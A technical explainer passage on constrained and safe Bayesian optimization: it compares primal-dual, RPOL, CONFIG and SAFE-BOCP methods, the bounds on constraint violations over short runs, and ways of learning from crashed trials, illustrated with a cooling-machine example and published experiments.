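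Both tests score a method by the regret plus violation of its best trial so far, which isn't what the theorem limits. A method could therefore make many bad violations and still score perfectly. The results support CONFIG as a way to find the optimum, but they don't show whether it violates constraints less than constrained expected improvement does.

Lu and Paulson's 2022 method, the third competitor, adds a fixed penalty for settings whose lower bound on g is above zero. With a penalty weight of 0.2, it failed to find the optimum of the first function. On the reactor, with a weight of 3, it did about as well as CONFIG for the first 20 steps. CONFIG behaves like the same method with a very large weight. The weight is hard to choose in advance, which is a reason to let the search adjust it.

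### A price on violations

The method of Zhou and Ji for soft constraints starts with a price of zero and changes it after every trial. Converted to minimization, it runs the setting with the lowest value of

f(x) + φ_t g(x)

where φ_t is the price per unit of g at trial t. It then sets the next price to

φ_{t+1} = max{0, φ_t + ηg(x_t)}

with a step size η. The price rises after a violation and falls after a trial below the limit. Methods of this kind are called primal-dual, because they solve the original (primal) problem of choosing a setting together with a second (dual) problem of choosing the price.

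Since f and g are unknown, the algorithm replaces them in both formulas with model estimates, which can be optimistic bounds or random draws. It also caps the weight on the constraint. Each step needs only an unconstrained search and one line of arithmetic, without computing a set of permitted settings.

The penalty rate is easiest to follow if the search already knows f and g. The earlier example of a soft constraint on the cooling machine had three settings: A (1,000 watts, 1 K under the limit), B (900 watts, 1 K over) and C (980 watts, exactly at the limit). If the penalty rate starts at zero and each kelvin of violation raises it by 20 watts per kelvin, B has the lowest total of power and penalty at rates of 0, 20 and 40. After three violations the rate is 60, so B's total is 960 watts and A's is 940, since A gets a credit for being under the limit. The search switches to A, the rate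 falls back to 40, and from then on the two settings alternate.

After 100 trials, the search has used B 51 times and A 49 times. The average power is 949 watts and the signed sum is only +2 K, but the cumulative violation is 51 K. The search never uses C, the best safe setting, because at every penalty weight either A or B has lower penalized power.

This behavior may explain the primal-dual method's results in the first test by Xu and colleagues. Over the same 30 starting points and 30 steps, the method sometimes got stuck at a local minimum or an unsafe setting, and its average score stayed above zero. The score rewards a single setting that is both safe and optimal, whereas a primal-dual search may reach its target only by averaging over several settings. The test shows that the method is a poor choice for finding one safe setting, but it provides little evidence of how the method performs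 on soft constraints.

### Why the price stays bounded

The price update leads directly to a limit on the signed sum. Each trial raises the price by at least ηg(x_t), so after T trials

g(x₁) + … + g(x_T) ≤ φ_{T+1}/η

The signed sum of constraint values therefore stays bounded if the dual variable does. Bounding the dual variable requires Slater's condition, which Zhou and Ji state as the existence of a probability distribution over settings whose average constraint value is at most −m, for some margin m > 0. At least one setting s must then be at least m below the limit, but the operator doesn't need to know which one.

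If the price is high enough, s is cheaper than any unsafe setting. An unsafe setting x can win only if f(x) + φg(x) ≤ f(s) − φm, and therefore only if

φ ≤ (f(s) − f(x))/m

On the cooling machine, setting A is 1 K below the limit and uses at most 100 watts more than any other setting. Once the penalty weight exceeds 100 watts per kelvin, A scores better than every setting at or above the limit. The algorithm then picks a setting below the limit, and the weight falls. The weight therefore can't rise beyond 100 watts per kelvin plus one step. Halving A's margin would roughly double both this bound and the possible signed sum of violations.

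The step size η sets the balance between violations and regret. If G is the largest possible size of g, the regret in this simplified case is at most ηG²T/2, and the signed sum of g is at most about 1/η times the largest value of the constraint's multiplier. A step size proportional to 1/√T makes both bounds grow as √T. When the search has to learn f and g, estimation errors add confidence interval widths to both bounds, which then grow as γ√T.

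Without Slater's condition, there may be no finite penalty weight large enough to prevent violations. Suppose a setting x saves 100x watts and exceeds the temperature limit by x² kelvins, so that only x = 0 is safe. With penalty weight φ, the search maximizes 100x − φx² and chooses x = 50/φ, which violates the constraint for every finite φ.

The condition also creates a practical difficulty, because an algorithm that caps the penalty on violations needs an estimate of the margin. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, by Liu, Shi and colleagues (2021), suggests estimating it by running a known safe option for a while. An operator who can do that already has the safe starting point that a strict search needs.

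### Slack

A primal-dual search can bring the signed sum down to zero or below by tightening the constraint slightly. It updates the dual variable with g(x_t) + ε instead of g(x_t), where the slack ε is a small positive number, so the dual variable controls the sum of g + ε. If that sum is at most C√T for some constant C, the signed sum of g is at most C√T − εT, which is zero when ε = C/√T.

On the cooling machine with the same price step, a slack of 0.2 K raises the price by 24 after each trial of B and lowers it by 16 after each trial of A. The search soon settles into a cycle of three trials of A and two of B. The signed sum peaks at +3 K, stays at or below zero from the 14th trial onward, and is −18 K after 100 trials. The average power is 959 watts, 10 more than without slack.

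To lower the average constraint value by ε, the search can move a share ε/m of its trials to the setting with margin m. Here that share is 0.2, and each moved trial uses 50 watts more than the previous average of 950, which raises the average by 10 watts. If the slack ε shrinks as 1/√T, the extra power use summed over all trials grows as √T, so the regret keeps the same growth rate with a larger constant. Zhou and Ji accept this larger regret to make the signed violation bounded or zero.

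Slack helps much less with the unsigned total. In the example, the cumulative violation falls only from 51 K to 41 K, because the search still uses B in two of every five trials.

### A price that never falls

Guo and colleagues remove the offset by changing both formulas. Their method, RPOL, replaces negative constraint values with zero, an operation called rectification. Converted to minimization, it runs the setting with the lowest value of

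l_f(x) + Q_t max{l_g(x), 0}

where l_f and l_g are lower confidence bounds. The price Q_t starts at 1. After each trial it becomes the larger of √t and Q_t plus the measured excess. A safe setting receives no discount for being far below the limit, and a safe trial never lowers the price.

With the same three settings and f and g known exactly, the penalized power is now 1,000 watts for A and 980 watts for C, whatever the penalty weight. Suppose the algorithm measures power in units of 25 watts, so that a weight of 1 adds 25 watts per kelvin of violation. B's penalized power is 925, 950 and 975 watts in the first three trials, so the search chooses B each time. In the fourth trial it reaches 1,000 watts, so the search switches to C and stays there. Over 100 trials, the cumulative violation is 3 K, compared with 51 K for the primal-dual method, while the average power is 978 watts instead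 of 949.

The result depends on the units. If the algorithm measured power in single watts, the penalty weight would start at 1 watt per kelvin and rise by 1 after each violation. The search would then use B for 79 trials before the weight reached 80. The operator should therefore scale f so that a weight of 1 is already meaningful.

Part of the violation bound comes from keeping the penalty weight at or above √t. At each trial, the best safe setting x* carries no penalty, so the algorithm can choose another setting only if its penalty is no larger than its apparent advantage in f. If N_f is the norm bound on f, that advantage is at most 2N_f plus the interval width for f. Dividing by a penalty weight of about √t gives the largest value that l_g(x_t) can have, and adding the interval width for g gives the largest violation. The terms 2N_f/√t sum to about 4N_f√T, and the interval widths sum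 to order γ√T, as for CONFIG. The proof doesn't need Slater's condition because it never relies on the penalty weight falling.

RPOL uses a lower bound as its estimate of g, as CONFIG does, although Guo and colleagues call the estimate pessimistic. As the penalty weight rises, RPOL approaches CONFIG's rule and avoids only settings that are almost certainly unsafe. Noise makes the weight rise faster. At a setting exactly on the limit, with sensor noise of 1 K, about half the readings exceed the limit, and the weight rises by 0.4 per trial on average even though no violation has occurred.

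RPOL is more practical than CONFIG in that it solves an unconstrained problem at each step. It also extends to delayed readings and to systems that change over time. For a changing system, the bound grows as T^(3/4), leaving aside γ and the amount of change. Over 10,000 trials, this factor is 1,000, compared with 100 for an unchanging system. Guo and colleagues report that RPOL achieved better rewards and smaller violations than CONFIG in their experiments.

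### What the bounds are worth at 20 to 100 trials

A growth rate describes long runs, but most physical systems allow only a few dozen trials. In runs that short, the constants matter more than the rate.

If the norm of g is at most N and the prior standard deviation is 1, no single violation can exceed N, so the total over T trials can't exceed NT. CONFIG's bound, 4β√((T + 2)γ), is useful only if it is smaller than NT. A valid β is at least N, and usually larger because of noise. We can estimate γ for the one-control machine with a lengthscale of 0.1 and a model noise variance of 1 + 2/T, the value that Guo and colleagues use. Dividing the trials equally among the settings 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gives 3.8 nats for 20 trials and 7.6 for 100. The true γ can only be larger, so these figures understate the bound.

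| Controls | Trials | Trivial bound | CONFIG's bound is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20N | 37N |
| 1 | 100 | 100N | 111N |
| 3 | 100 | 100N | 236N |

The last row uses 100 different points from a grid with the same spacing in each direction. In all three cases, the theorem permits more violation than the machine could produce.

Replacing the valid β with the usual value of 2 still leaves the bound too loose to be useful over 100 trials. With noise of 0.5 K and a prior standard deviation of 5 K, the formula with the actual noise level gives a bound of at least 570 K on the total violation for the one-control machine. Under the same prior, violations from randomly picked settings would add up to about 200 K on average. An optimistic search will normally do much better than random picks, but the bound can't be used to prove this for so few trials.

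The bounds for slack have even larger constants. Liu and colleagues prove, with explicit constants, that the expected signed violation of their algorithm is zero after a fixed number of rounds. In their setting, the reward is linear in known features, costs lie between −1 and 1, and the algorithm receives the current cost of every option before it chooses. With one constraint, the guarantee begins after about 38,000 rounds for m = 1, the largest margin they allow, and after about 247,000 for m = 0.5. The tightened problem is certain to have a solution only once the slack, which is √(6/t) at round t, is smaller than m. For m = 0.25, this takes 96 rounds, which is almost all of a 100-trial run.

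As of 2022, constrained expected improvement had no known guarantee of finding the optimum. In *Convergence Rates of Constrained Expected Improvement*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that with exact measurements and a safe initial trial, the regret of the best safe trial falls roughly as 1/√T for the squared-exponential kernel. This rate does not account for violations made along the way. In their first theorem, the constraint multiplies the bound by 1/Φ(−N), where N is the norm bound on g. This factor is 6 for N = 1, 44 for N = 2 and 741 for N = 3, so here too the constant can matter more than the rate in a short run.

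For a short run, the operator can get a more useful figure from the steps of the proof than from the final formula. Before each trial, the model gives the largest plausible violation, max{u_g(x), 0}. If it predicts 1 K under the limit with a standard deviation of 0.8 K, the trial adds at most 0.6 K at β = 2. Summing these values over the trials made replaces the worst-case γ with the uncertainty the search actually faced, and the operator can stop when the sum becomes too large.

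## Can the share of unsafe trials be held to a target if the model is wrong?

The violation budgets and growth bounds above depend on the Gaussian process, either through its probabilities or through a known limit on the norm of g. Zhang and colleagues avoid this dependence by limiting the violation rate, the share of trials that violate the constraint. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, chooses trials as SafeOpt does but adjusts the safety margin β after each one. The margin grows if violations have been too frequent and shrinks if they have been rare.

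The idea comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a model's predictions into intervals that contain the true value with a chosen frequency. The basic version measures the model's errors on past data and makes the intervals wide enough to cover, say, 90% of those errors. This works if past and new data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A search breaks that condition because it picks each trial based on the results of earlier ones. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022), a wrong model's intervals can become unreliable where the search concentrates its trials.

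*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) removed the condition by correcting the intervals as data arrive. The method widens the next interval if the last one missed the true value and narrows it slightly if the last one contained it. In a test on stock volatility with a 90% target, the corrected intervals for Fannie Mae stayed near the target through the 2008 financial crisis, while uncorrected intervals did not. SAFE-BOCP applies the same correction to safety, using constraint violations in place of misses.

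### The running count

Let v_t be 1 if trial t violates the constraint and 0 if it is safe. After each trial, the search updates a running count D:

D_{t+1} = D_t + η(v_t − a)

Here η is the step size and a is the target rate. With a 10% target and a step size of 1, a violation raises the count by 0.9 and a safe trial lowers it by 0.1, so nine safe trials offset one violation.

The count determines the next margin through

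Φ(β_{t+1}) = (1 + D_{t+1})/2

where a count below 0 is treated as 0 and a count above 1 as 1. A setting passes the test u_g(x) ≤ 0 when the model gives it at least a probability Φ(β) of being safe, so the count translates directly into a required chance of safety. That chance is 50% at a count of zero or less and 95% at 0.9. At 1 or more, β is infinite and the search may run only the seed.

Suppose the count for the cooling machine starts at zero and the first two trials overheat the compressor:

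| Trials completed | Latest results | Count | Required chance of safety | Violation rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Violation | 0.9 | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | Violation | 1.8 | Seed only | 100% |
| 10 | Eight safe trials at the seed | 1.0 | Seed only | 20% |
| 11 | Safe trial at the seed | 0.9 | 95% | 18% |
| 20 | Nine more safe trials | 0 | 50% | 10% |

### Why the model does not matter for the rate

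Adding up the updates over T trials with V violations gives D_{T+1} = D_1 + η(V − aT), or

V = aT + (D_{T+1} − D_1)/η

The number of violations can therefore exceed aT only if the count ends above its starting value, and the count cannot rise far. When it is at 1 or more, the next trial takes place at the seed, which is safe, so the count falls. When it is below 1, a violation raises it by η(1 − a). It therefore always stays below 1 + η(1 − a), which means that

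V < aT + (1 − D_1)/η + 1 − a

In the example, V is less than 0.1T + 1.9. This allows at most 3 violations in 20 trials, 11 in 100 and 101 in 1,000.

This argument does not depend on the Gaussian process. Suppose the model is so bad that every new setting it classifies as safe overheats the compressor. The search then runs nine trials at the seed for each violation, and the violation rate still approaches 10%. However, the search would find no useful setting. The guarantee covers only the violation rate, and finding better settings still depends on the model.

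The argument requires a seed that is safe every time the search returns to it, and a correct report on each trial before the next one begins. If the seed overheats on a hot afternoon, the number of unsafe trials keeps rising and the search has no safe setting to return to. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same rule to decisions in general and stress that a safe fallback may not exist. Prediction intervals always have one, because an interval can be widened to include every possible value.

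Lekeufack and colleagues also relax the condition for systems that cannot become safe immediately, such as a robot that needs time to change course. The fallback only has to keep the average loss low over a fixed number of steps, K. The bound is then looser, allowing up to K − 1 additional violations.

### Short runs and the step size

For a planned number of trials, Zhang and colleagues offset the possible excess by aiming below the permitted rate α. They choose the internal target a that makes the bound on V equal to αT:

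a = (αT − 1 − (1 − D_1)/η)/(T − 1)

With α = 10%, a step size of 1 and a starting count of zero, the internal target depends strongly on the length of the run:

| Planned trials | Internal target | Safe trials needed to repay one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | Repayment impossible |
| 25 | 2.1% | 47 |
| 50 | 6.1% | 15.3 |
| 100 | 8.1% | 11.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.8% | 9.2 |

In a 20-trial run, the first violation confines the search to the seed for the rest of the run. In a run of fewer than ten trials, a 10% target permits no violations, but the first trial needs only a 50% chance of being safe, so it alone can break the target. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for every positive target, so the theorem needs an additional condition on the length of the run.

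A larger step size reduces the excess that the internal target must offset. With η = 10, the internal target for 100 trials rises to 9.0%, but each violation then adds about 9 to the count, so the search switches abruptly between a 50% requirement and the seed.

A small step size changes the margin gradually but allows more violations before the optimizer becomes more cautious. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 on long records of daily share prices. With a 10% target, their bound keeps the rate over T steps within 181/T of the target, so it takes 18,100 steps to guarantee a rate within one percentage point of the target. In a simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, a robot crossing a space full of pedestrians collided with people when the step size was near zero, because its planner barely learned to keep its distance.

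### Noisy safety reports

With a noisy sensor, an unsafe trial can look safe and escape the count, so the limit on violations no longer holds in every run. The second version of SAFE-BOCP therefore counts a trial as a violation unless its reading is at least a buffer ω below the limit. Zhang and colleagues choose ω so that a reading understates the temperature by that much with a probability of at most

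1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T)

If the errors are independent, the count includes every real violation with probability at least 1 − δ. The violation rate then stays within its target with at least that probability, even if the Gaussian process is wrong.

The buffer ω can be large. For 100 trials, δ = 0.1 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 K, it is about 3.1 K. A setting that is really 1 K under the limit would be counted as a violation 98% of the time.

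False alarms can also occur at the seed, although the published proof assumes that a retreat always lowers the count. The true violation rate remains protected, because a high count keeps the search at the seed, where no real violations occur. But the search may never leave the seed. If the seed is 2 K under the limit, about 86% of trials there are recorded as violations, and the count keeps climbing. For the count to fall on average, the seed must be about 4.5 K under the limit. Averaging several temperature readings per trial would reduce the noise and therefore the required distance.

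If the operator doesn't know the noise distribution, Zhang and colleagues estimate it from noise samples and add a safety allowance to the estimated error probability. For 25 trials with δ = 0.1, the estimate plus the allowance must stay below 0.42%. Making the estimate valid with 95% confidence requires about 85,000 independent noise samples, and for 100 trials it requires about 1.35 million. A temperature sensor that records one independent reading per second could collect 85,000 samples in a day, but a laboratory test on patients could not.

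### Tests with a wrong model

Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on artificial functions of one control, where higher objective values are better. In the main test, both methods used a lengthscale of 2.7 instead of the correct 0.9, so their models predicted that safety extended much further than it did. The table gives results after 20 trials with exact readings. The permitted rate of unsafe trials was 10% for SAFE-BOCP, while SafeOpt's target was zero.

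| Model | Method | Violation rate | Share of the best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | SafeOpt | 0% | About 83% |
| Correct | SAFE-BOCP | Within 10% | 84.5% |
| Lengthscale too long | SafeOpt | Above 10% | Above 87.5% |
| Lengthscale too long | SAFE-BOCP | Within 10% | About 87.5% |

When the model was correct, tolerating violations improved the result by only about 1.5 percentage points. SAFE-BOCP's main advantage was that it kept to its target when the model was wrong. The wrong model even led to better settings, probably because its long lengthscale made distant settings look safe sooner.

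A longer test used the wrong model for 50 trials, with a target of at most 30% unsafe trials. SAFE-BOCP stayed within the target throughout and reached 97.5% of the best value by trial 20. SafeOpt reached 94.5% by trial 25, but by then more than 30% of its trials had been unsafe. SAFE-BOCP also met targets of 10% and 20%, and its results improved as the target rose.

In tests with noisy readings, Zhang and colleagues required the share of unsafe trials to stay at or below 10% in at least 90% of runs, each with 25 trials. SAFE-BOCP met this requirement with both the correct and the wrong model. With the wrong model, SafeOpt met it only when the noise variance was at least 0.1, because more noise widens its safety margin. With the correct model, the two methods' objective values differed by no more than five percentage points.

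Two further tests used more realistic problems. In one, the methods recommended 100 films to each of ten users, and a rating below 4 out of 5 counted as a violation. SafeOpt exceeded its target of zero violations, while SAFE-BOCP kept the share of poor recommendations within the permitted rates. The other test adjusted the temperature and acidity of a simulated chemical reaction over 50 trials. SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level, but SafeOpt met its target only when the noise was high.

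These tests support the safety guarantee, but they do not show that SAFE-BOCP uses its permitted violations well, because Zhang and colleagues compared it only with SafeOpt and not with other methods that tolerate violations, such as VABO or XsF.

### When the safety report is an estimate

The blood-pressure trial of Avery and colleagues lacks the reliable report that the argument requires, because nobody observes how a patient would have fared on the standard treatment. Avery and colleagues estimate this outcome with a second conformal prediction, using earlier data from the standard treatment. They train a model on part of the data and measure how far the outcomes in the rest exceed its predictions. Adding the 99th percentile of these errors to a new prediction gives an upper bound whose probability ε of being too low is at most 1%.

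The search counts a violation if the new drug does worse than this upper bound by more than the permitted margin. Its fallback is the standard treatment, which satisfies the constraint by definition. The target for detected violations, which leaves room for those the bound misses, is

(α − ε)/(1 − ε)

For α = 5% and ε = 1%, this is about 4%. If the new drug has to match four standard treatments, each with its own 1% error, only about 1% remains.

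Unlike SAFE-BOCP, the method also assumes that the earlier patients are comparable to the new ones. If the new patients are older, for example, Avery and colleagues give more weight to older patients in the earlier data, and the guarantee depends on those weights being right. If the patient population changes gradually, they give every second patient the standard treatment to keep the comparison data current. This halves the number of patients who can test new settings.

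Their theorem states that each trial is safe with a probability of at least 1 − α, but the proof treats the violation rate over a whole run as the probability of a violation in each trial. Errors in the estimated bounds also make the violation rate vary between runs. If ε = 1% and the errors are independent, at least two of 100 bounds are too low in 26% of runs, so a run can exceed the total target even if its detected violations do not. The argument therefore gives better support for a limit of about α on the average rate over many runs than for a guarantee for each patient or run.

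Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reaction, film ratings and artificial functions, with α = 10%, ε = 1% and ten repetitions. Detected violations stayed below 10%, and only a few of them were real. A version given the true baseline came closer to the permitted rate, while an unconstrained search far exceeded it. The step size of 0.2 may partly explain the method's low violation rate, because it lowers the internal target to about 3% for 100 trials and a starting count of zero.

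A wider permitted margin led to fewer retreats to the standard treatment and better objective values. Noisy data or a poor prediction model caused more retreats, but the share of unsafe trials still met the target. Wrong weights, however, undermined the guarantee. Ignoring a sudden change in the population was most harmful when the change came early in the run.

### Severity, single trials and clusters

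Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate alone is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine. One reason is that the running count does not measure the size of a violation. In *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022) prove that the same kind of update can control the average of any bounded loss, and Lekeufack and colleagues prove a similar result for decisions.

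For the cooling machine, the loss could be the excess divided by 10 K, capped at 1. With a target of 0.05 and a step size of 1, an excess of 2 K raises the count by 0.15 and an excess of 10 K raises it by 0.95. An excess of 30 K also raises it by 0.95, because the loss has to be bounded. Avery and colleagues leave using such losses in Bayesian optimization to future work.

A 10% rate also does not limit each trial's risk to 10%. When the count is at or below zero, the search accepts settings with a predicted 50% chance of safety, and the true chance may be lower. Long safe periods make this worse by pushing the count further down. With the 10% target and a step size of 1, fifty safe trials lower the count to −5. If a fan then fails and only the seed remains safe, the search can run seven unsafe trials in a row before it retreats.

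Resetting negative counts to zero would reduce that number to two. The bound on V would still hold, because a reset can only raise the count and make the search more cautious. But the search would lose the unused allowance from its safe trials.

Feldman and colleagues found that errors tend to cluster in practice. They tested prediction intervals on five datasets, including electricity prices and wind power, with a permitted miss rate of 10%. To measure clustering, they used a counter that rises by 1 with each consecutive miss and returns to zero after a hit. Three misses in a row add 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 to its total, compared with 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for three separate misses. If misses were independent, the counter would average 1/9, but the observed averages were higher. When they used the counter as the loss, with a target of 1/9, they controlled both the clustering and the miss rate.

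That control still applies only to the long-run average, so violations can cluster at the start of a short run. SAFE-BOCP's guarantee also covers only the planned number of trials, so an operator who stops early may miss the target. Starting the count at 0.9 instead of zero reduces this risk. The first trial must then have a 95% chance of being safe, and the first violation within the first ten trials forces an immediate retreat. The higher starting count also raises the internal target for 100 trials from 8.1% to 9.0%, which allows more violations later in the run.

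## What can be learned from a trial that crashes?

SAFE-BOCP's running count depends only on whether each trial was safe. But the Gaussian process that helps choose the next trial has to be fitted to numbers, and some trials return none. If a protective switch stops the compressor after two minutes, the cooling machine never settles, so the operator has no settled power or temperature to record and knows only that the trial crashed.

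Stenger and colleagues list several causes of crashes in controller tuning. The system may become unstable, an operator or an automatic safety function may stop the trial, or the objective may grow so large that its value is useless. *Feasible-First Exploration for Constrained ML Deployment Optimization in Crash-Prone Hierarchical Search Spaces* (2026) covers tuning the deployment of machine-learning models. It distinguishes settings that crash from settings that run but break a constraint, such as a memory limit. It caps the total number of trials but not the number of crashes.

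Methods for learning from crashes assume that the operator can tolerate some. Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, consider only robots for which failure is undesirable but not catastrophic. von Rohr, Stenger and colleagues (2024), in *Local Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning with Crash Constraints*, require an automatic or manual procedure that restores the system after each crash.

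### The information in a crash

If the operator leaves a crash out of the data, the model does not change, so a search that always runs the highest-scoring setting picks the same setting again, which may crash again. *SLO-Guard* (2026), which tunes software for serving language models, therefore follows the principle that a crash should influence the rest of the search.

A crash carries some information about g. Suppose the compressor cuts out whenever g is above 0. In the one-control example, where one unit is 5 K, the model's prediction for g at an untested setting has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A crash there rules out the lower half of this distribution, and the remaining half has a mean of about 0.8, or 4 K over the limit. The crash also lowers the chance that a setting one lengthscale away is safe from 50% to 29%.

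A measured violation would be more useful than a crash because it shows how badly the setting failed. A reading of +1 would lower the chance of safety at the neighboring setting to 22%, while a reading of +0.1 would lower it only to 47%. A crash doesn't reveal the size of the violation, so the model lowers the chance of safety nearby by the same amount whether the setting barely failed or failed badly.

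### Substitute values

The simplest remedy is to enter a made-up value of f for the crash, usually a fixed penalty worse than any value the operator expects. The model treats it as an ordinary reading, and the rest of the search stays the same.

The size of the penalty can distort the model. Suppose the power model for the one-control machine has a prior mean of 1,000 watts, a prior standard deviation of 100 watts and a lengthscale of 0.1. A trial at 0.35 uses 1,000 watts, and a trial at 0.45 crashes. The worst earlier reading, taken at a setting far from both, was 1,100 watts. The table shows how the value entered for the crash changes the predicted power at two untested settings.

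| Value entered for the crash | Predicted power at 0.25 | Predicted power at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, 5,000 W | −472 W | 3,197 W |
| Worst reading so far, 1,100 W | 963 W | 1,055 W |
| Pessimistic prediction, 1,239 W | 912 W | 1,131 W |

With the fixed penalty, the model predicts negative power at 0.25. A smooth curve that rises by 4,000 watts between 0.35 and 0.45 is already steep at 0.35, so it drops far below 1,000 watts at settings below 0.35. The search would try 0.25 for a saving that does not exist, and it would avoid 0.40, which is safe.

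Refitting the lengthscale does not solve the problem. *Benchmark of Bayesian Optimization and Metaheuristics for Control Engineering Tuning Problems* (Stenger and Abel, 2022) explains that a jump in the data makes the fitted lengthscale short, which worsens predictions over the whole search range. With a lengthscale of 0.03, for example, settings 0.1 apart have a correlation of only 0.004, so a trial at one gives almost no information about the other.

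Data from before the crash can sometimes replace the penalty. Some studies of walking robots score a fall by how far the robot walked before it, so worse gaits get worse scores. The cooling machine has no equally natural score. Its power in the two minutes before a cut-out might be low because the compressor was still speeding up, and the failed setting would then look excellent. Marco and colleagues note that data from a failed trial may also be scarce or corrupted. According to Stenger and colleagues, designing a score that changes smoothly between failed and successful trials can take a lot of expert knowledge.

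### Failed runs in materials growth

Wakabayashi, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth*, assign a failed trial the worst value measured so far. This rule, which they call floor padding, needs no constant chosen in advance. They compared it with fixed penalties on two artificial functions with failure regions, using 100 trials and five repetitions.

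The fixed penalties were 0 and 1, with signs reversed so that lower values are better. On the first function, the penalty of 0 gave faster early progress, but the penalty of 1 gave a better final result. On the second function, the penalty of 0 made good settings hard to find. Floor padding made quick early progress on both functions, although it ended behind the penalty of 1 on the first. Its main advantage is that the operator doesn't have to choose a penalty and risk a very poor choice.

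Wakabayashi and colleagues then used floor padding to grow thin films of strontium ruthenate, a metallic material used for electrodes in oxide electronics. They varied the ruthenium flow, the growth temperature and the distance between an ozone nozzle and the film. They measured quality by the ratio of the film's electrical resistivity at 300 K to its resistivity at 4 K. A high ratio indicates a pure film, so f is the negative of the ratio. They counted a run as a failure if the intended crystal structure did not form.

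One of the five random starting runs failed, and the algorithm assigned it 13.1, the worst ratio measured so far. The best of the five had a ratio of 33.4. Within 35 runs the search reached 80.1, the highest ratio reported for films of this material stretched by the crystal underneath. An earlier study by the group had varied one control at a time, within a range where the film was known to form. The new search could cover a wider range of all three controls because failed runs no longer left gaps in the data. The group ran no comparison search on the real equipment, so the results don't show that floor padding works better there than other remedies.

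### Virtual data points

A penalty can also be based on the model's predictions. Stenger and Abel first fit the Gaussian process to the successful trials alone. At each crashed setting, they take the predicted mean of f plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and limit the result to the range of successful readings. They add these virtual data points to the real ones, refit the model and choose the next trial. They recalculate the values before every trial, so the penalties change as results accumulate.

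Von Rohr and colleagues use a version without the upper limit. Let x̂ be the crashed setting and x_c the current setting of the search. The virtual value is

ŷ = max{μ_f(x̂), μ_f(x_c)} + βσ_f(x̂), with β = 3

In the cooling example, the model trained on successful trials predicts 1,000 watts at 0.45, with a standard deviation of 79.5 watts. The virtual value is therefore 1,000 + 3 × 79.5, or about 1,239 watts, which is high enough to discourage further trials nearby but avoids the huge jump that the fixed penalty creates.

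The maximum in the formula matters when the best settings lie close to the crash region. If power falls steadily toward the cut-out, the model may predict lower power at the crashed setting than at the current one. The formula then bases the penalty on the prediction at the current setting, so the crashed setting is always scored worse than the current one.

The penalty still depends on the distance from successful trials, not on how serious the crash was. If a setting crashes only 0.01 away from a successful trial, the model's standard deviation there is about 10 watts, and the penalty adds only 30 watts. Stenger and Abel's version can be weaker still, because its upper limit makes a crash look no worse than an ordinary trial if all successful trials used about the same power.

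Stenger and Abel tested eleven versions of Bayesian optimization against seven other search methods and further baselines on ten simulated controller-tuning problems, many with large crash regions. Virtual data points made Bayesian optimization more efficient, but other methods performed best with 25 trials per control. Pattern search, which tests points around the current best setting, came first on problems with two controls, and a hybrid of pattern search and Bayesian optimization came first on those with three to five. These two methods improved controller performance by 6.6% on average over random search, though that figure measures the effect of the choice of search method, not the benefit of handling crashes.

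Von Rohr and colleagues combined virtual points with a local search. The search runs a small batch of trials to estimate the direction in which f falls fastest, then moves a short distance that way. The virtual points tilt the estimated direction away from past crashes. If the new setting crashes, the search returns to the tested setting with the best predicted objective. If crashes are deterministic, so that a setting that worked once will work again, this always leaves the operator with a working controller. The researchers applied the method to three kinds of controller for a simulated system of connected water tanks and one controller on real hardware.

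### A separate classifier

All of these substitutes put the information about crashes into the model of the objective. The search can instead learn a separate classifier, a model that estimates the probability of a crash at each setting. Chakrabarty, Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Extremum seeking controller tuning for heat pump optimization using failure-robust Bayesian optimization*, use the score

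expected improvement × (1 − predicted probability of failure)

This has the same form as constrained expected improvement. The model of the objective learns only from successful trials, and the classifier learns from the success or failure of every trial.

They tuned a controller for a simulated air conditioner whose model has as many equations as VABO's simulator. While the machine runs, the controller adjusts the expansion valve and both fan speeds to search for the lowest power. Each trial sets 12 parameters that determine how the controller searches. Bad combinations make the system unstable, and more than 30 attempts to tune the controller by hand all failed.

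The search with the classifier found a controller that settled at 300 watts in about one hour. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, given the same number of trials, found one that fluctuated around 370 watts and took more than four hours to settle. The machine's efficiency, its cooling output divided by its electrical power, was 6.81 with the first controller and 5.44 with the second. An exhaustive search found that the lowest possible power was 285 watts.

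Each search had 500 trials, according to the description of the experiment, although one caption gives 1,000. Each trial covers two hours of operation, so 500 would take about six weeks on a real machine. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran them in simulation, where each took 10 to 15 minutes and a crash damaged nothing.

They also tested the method on a smaller artificial system with eight parameters, starting from 100 random trials. Failures gradually became rarer, and none occurred after iteration 750 of 900. Failures continued at a fairly constant rate under ordinary Bayesian optimization. The final cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, was 0.03 with the classifier and 0.42 without it.

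The method's details suit long simulations better than short physical runs. The classifier updates only once every 100 iterations to save computing time. The model of the objective ignores failures, so a crash does not change either factor in the score until the next update. The search also runs 10 to 20 of every 100 trials where the classifier is least certain. These trials improve the classifier's estimate of the failure region, but some will crash.

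More frequent updates would be possible, but a classifier also adds a second model with its own parameters to fit, as Stenger and colleagues note. In tests by Wakabayashi and colleagues, adding a classifier reduced the effect of a badly chosen penalty but slowed progress on the first function. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) calls floor padding combined with a classifier the more conservative search. Slower progress may be acceptable if it prevents expensive failures, but the published curves compare only the best values found, so they don't show whether failures were prevented.

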